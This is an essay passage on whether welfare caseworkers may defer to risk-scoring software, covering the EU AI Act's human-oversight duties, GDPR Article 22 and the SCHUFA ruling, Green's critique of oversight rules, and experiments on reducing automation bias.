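The first possible verdict is that a change in officials' motives matters only because of its results. Someone who accepts this has to say that if two offices always made the same decisions, it wouldn't matter that the staff of one despised the applicants. She also has to count results that take a long time to appear, including mistakes that many institutions repeat, faults that nobody complains about, and errors that officials will miss if they have lost the habit of looking. She therefore can't approve of deference just because an office made fewer mistakes in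 its first year with the software.

According to the second verdict, the loss of attention and concern matters in itself, but better results can outweigh it. In the example, this leads to the same choice as the first verdict, because the attentive reviewer also makes the fewest mistakes. The two verdicts can lead to different choices only when attention doesn't improve the results. Suppose that with new software, a deferring reviewer wrongly refused 60 applicants and an attentive one wrongly refused 61, because she occasionally overrode a correct recommendation. Someone who thinks attention is valuable in itself might accept the extra wrong refusal so that a person considers all 1,000 applicants, but would have to justify this to the person who lost his benefit. Someone unwilling to do that values attention only as a tie-breaker, and in practice their view hardly differs from the first verdict.

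Her position is easier to defend when attention only takes extra time. The judge can listen to the burglar for ten minutes without making the burglar's sentence longer. Most people would probably think those ten minutes worthwhile, even if they wouldn't accept a single extra wrong refusal to get more attentive caseworkers.

A third view is that officials in some roles should never defer, however good the results. One reason is that recognition respect, according to Susienka, requires a person to take responsibility for a decision about someone's life or liberty. Calo and Citron suggest another in *The Automated Administrative State*, where they argue that the legitimacy of government agencies rests on faith in their expertise, which is why they have been given so much power. An agency whose officials adopt a score they can't assess has a weaker claim to that power. The agency might reply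 that choosing and testing good software takes expertise too, but this defends the people who chose the software better than it defends a reviewer who never opens a case file.

Someone who wants to ban deference has to accept more mistakes if attentive review turns out to be impossible. In the welfare office, caseworkers would then have to decide without the algorithm, and 55 more people would wrongly lose their benefit, 45 of them from group B. If she would lift the ban to prevent this, she holds the second verdict and gives attention a lot of weight. She also has to explain which roles the ban covers. Decisions about prison are the obvious case, but being refused money for food may be worse than a night in jail.

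The second verdict seems the most plausible. If two offices had identical records, most people would rather send their application to the one where someone would read it. This may be partly because they suspect the records won't stay identical, and people who judge only by results can share that suspicion. But the man who changed clinics seems to have a complaint against the reviewer for not caring enough to look, as well as one about the money. Someone whose file also went unread, but whose claim the software approved, has only the complaint against the reviewer, and it is probably a small one.

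Whether attentive review works matters more to the welfare office than the disagreement between the three verdicts. The office could test this by giving staff a random sample of the software's refusals and enough time to read them, then counting the mistakes they corrected and the new ones they made. If staff found many obvious mistakes, the office would have a reason to pay for more review under all three verdicts.

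## The duty of human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which may include software used by welfare offices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions made without human involvement. Neither law requires the reviewer to care about the claimant, so at most they give a reviewer who does care the chance to catch a mistake.

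### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

High-risk systems include software for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices. They also include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the caseworker's risk score would probably count as high-risk. Robodebt's averaging might not have counted, because the Act generally leaves out software that only applies rules written by people.

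Much of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
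2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or override its output;
5. stop it, with a button or something similar.

The law is unusual in mentioning a psychological bias by name, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. In the flight simulator, teaching students about automation bias didn't reduce their omission errors. An office could satisfy the second item by giving its reviewers similar training, and they could still overlook whatever the software fails to detect.

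The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 16%, compared with 40% if the second person just trusts the first.

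The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to pose a serious enough risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

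The requirement for authority addresses a problem that arose in Robodebt, where compliance officers sometimes knew that a debt was wrong but couldn't correct it. But the Act doesn't specify how long an overseer should have for each case, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a file takes fifteen minutes to read and the office allows four, the office has broken the law only if "support" includes time, which a regulator could reasonably decide it does.

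Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight and when an overseer has recognised her own automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that both are still hard to define.

### When these duties begin

The duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

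| High-risk system | Duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used for hiring, credit, benefits and similar decisions | From 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by EU safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use or on sale before those dates, for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already in use or on sale before those dates, for anyone else | Only after a significant change in its design |

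A welfare office that installs software in November 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless the software's design changes significantly before then. If the office waits until January 2028 and buys a newly released product, it must comply immediately. A private bank that keeps its old credit software unchanged may never have to comply.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some products if other safety laws protect people equally well.

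Because the duties haven't begun, nobody can yet say how they affect overseers.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The right in Article 22 is narrower than the moral right to a human decision that Susienka proposes.

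An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made one version of this harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). The case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the information, because that was a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders decided whom to lend to.

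The court disagreed. It reasoned that Article 22 applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score.
3. The decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

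The score was therefore itself a decision, as long as lenders drew "strongly" on it. The court also worried that otherwise SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. But the ruling didn't ban credit scores outright. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

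On this reasoning, the legal status of a score depends partly on how people use it. If bank staff treated the score as one fact among many, it might not count as a decision. But the court looked at how often a low score led to refusal, not at whether anyone had thought about the applicant. A bank could therefore make a score seem less decisive by having staff ignore it in a random tenth of cases, even if they considered no applicant more carefully.

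It isn't clear how far the ruling applies to a welfare office that runs its own software. The court was partly concerned that one company calculates a score and another acts on it. If one office does both, a claimant at least knows whom to ask for an explanation.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules like these can do more harm than good. Green studied 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

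Green objects to each approach. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding someone to approve the output, and a right to human review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it. Discretion often makes results worse, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. For example, London police checking facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies that require meaningful oversight defines it. They suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and consider all the evidence, but Green thinks these things are either very hard to achieve or unlikely to improve decisions.

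Green's second objection, which depends on the first, is that requiring people to oversee an algorithm creates a false sense of security if they can't do it. Governments can adopt bad software because a human is supposedly in charge, and when it goes wrong, they and the companies that sold it can blame that human. Green describes two American cases in which the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges still had discretion. So at least two courts have used human oversight to justify using an algorithm, as he fears.

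Green proposes requiring an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green doesn't want to ban algorithms or let them decide alone.

### How the law's defenders could answer

The best reply is that unreliable overseers can still be worth having. The attentive reviewer in the welfare office corrected only 25 of the software's 85 wrong refusals, but those 25 people got their benefit. Evidence since Green's article is also more encouraging. In the Colorado trial, teams that saw a risk score made better choices without simply following it. Article 14 treats oversight as one safeguard among several, particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A government would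 therefore be misusing the Act if it relied on a reviewer to make bad software acceptable.

Green's own proposal also depends on people doing their jobs honestly, and some of Robodebt's officials didn't. Requiring agencies to publish their evidence would help, since the early legal warning might have stopped Robodebt if the public had seen it. But an approval process can also give false reassurance.

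The disagreement depends largely on what governments would do without an oversight rule. Suppose caseworkers alone would wrongly refuse 140 applicants, while poor software would wrongly refuse 200, and a reviewer would correct 20 of the software's errors. If the office would have bought the software anyway, requiring a reviewer prevents 20 wrong refusals. If the government allows the software only because a reviewer is promised, the rule leads to 40 more wrong refusals than caseworkers alone would have made. Green shows that the second case can happen, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

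In both cases, the rule does better if reviewers catch more mistakes. Researchers have tested several ways to help them.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An office could hide the software's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge imaginary defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging for themselves.

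But people who judge first may resist good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with veterinary radiologists, who read animals' X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them more confident in it.

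Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation takes more time. If each file takes fifteen minutes, judging all 1,000 applications this way would take 250 hours, twice as long as reviewing only the software's 500 refusals. The office can't save time by giving the caseworker only the refusals, because she would then know what the software had recommended. It could instead have her judge a random tenth of all the applications this way, which would take 25 hours and show how often she and the software disagree.

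This measure does more than change behaviour, at least while it is in place. A caseworker who has already formed her own judgment isn't deferring, and she gets practice at noticing what is in a file. But she may gradually learn to imitate the software, as participants did in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*.

### Delays and other prompts to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this method and two others in an experiment with 199 people. One of the others made people wait for the AI's recommendation, and the other showed it only if they asked. Together, the three methods reduced how often people followed wrong recommendations, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced this most.

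The time these prompts take is easy to control. A half-minute delay on each of 500 refusals would add about four hours in total, while a button that reveals the recommendation adds almost no time. But a reviewer may not use the delay to think about the case.

The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, which is a reason to doubt that the designs change anyone's motives. A prompt seems to give people who already like to think a moment to do it, but it does less for a reviewer who just wants to finish her files.

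### Leaving the overseer a real choice

Software can also improve decisions by removing bad options, but this may make the overseer feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched videos of a delivery drone. Something went wrong in each of ten flights, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. An AI system left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one, depending on the group.

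In the first nine flights, the safe action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience a failure. They then rated how responsible they felt.

Those with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between people with two, four and six actions, so having one alternative seems to have been enough for people to feel responsible. (The study measured how responsible participants felt, not how much anyone else would have blamed them.)

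People with one available action also decided faster and crashed less in the first nine flights, but cutting the number of actions from six to two didn't make decisions detectably better or faster. People with one action could only accept or reject the AI's choice, and they rejected it in just 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer in such a case.

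People may have felt less responsible because they believed they had less control over a crash. Someone who can press only one button does have less control, so she is right to feel less responsible. Her answers don't show that she cared less about the drone, and participants' explanations of their choices suggested that they stayed engaged throughout.

The result still poses a problem for the AI Act. An overseer who can only accept or reject a recommendation has the power to disregard it, as the fourth item in Article 14 requires, but she may not feel that the decision is hers. A designer could make her feel more responsible by adding another option that nobody sensible would choose, but this would only make her easier to blame. The welfare office could instead give its reviewer a real choice by letting her ask the claimant for more evidence before deciding, though each request would take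 time.

### Planting mistakes for reviewers to find

An office could also add false refusals to a reviewer's files and count how many she catches, much as the NASA researchers did in the simulator. This would give a regulator a way to test whether oversight is effective. The office would also have to count the correct refusals she reverses, because otherwise she could pass by reversing everything.

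Planting mistakes could also make the caseworker check more, for a reason that has little to do with claimants. In the earlier example, she stopped checking when the software was wrong in 3.5% of cases, because checking was worth her effort only above 4%. Suppose the office adds ten files with planted mistakes to every 1,000 real files. Then 45 of the 1,010 files, or about 4.5%, contain a mistake. If she minds missing a planted mistake as much as a real one, she starts checking again and finds half of the real mistakes too.

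If she cares only about claimants, the planted mistakes give her no new reason to check, since finding one helps nobody. The method works on people who don't want to fail a test. This fits the experiment in which students made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy. The ten extra files would take two and a half hours to read, but she would spend most of the added time on the other thousand.

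### Whether a legal duty can make someone care

Tests of these measures mostly show changes in behaviour while the measures were in place. A law can require an office to adopt them, and an inspector can check that it has. But formal accountability may not change how responsible a caseworker feels, as with the professional pilots. If the law can preserve her concern for claimants, it is probably by giving her the time and authority to act on it. An official who can correct a wrong debt has less reason to stop caring about it, or to resign, than one who cannot.

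A badly designed duty of oversight could make things worse by discouraging the overrides it is meant to allow. For example, to show regulators that it takes oversight seriously, an office might ask for a written explanation of every override, as Allegheny County did for overrides of mandatory labels.

The office could instead ask reviewers to write a sentence about the claimant's own evidence with every refusal, whether or not they agree with the software. At two minutes each, writing these sentences for 500 refusals would take about seventeen hours. Some reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence every time. But a reviewer who had to write something true about the man who changed clinics would have to open his file, and might see the note that explains his dates.
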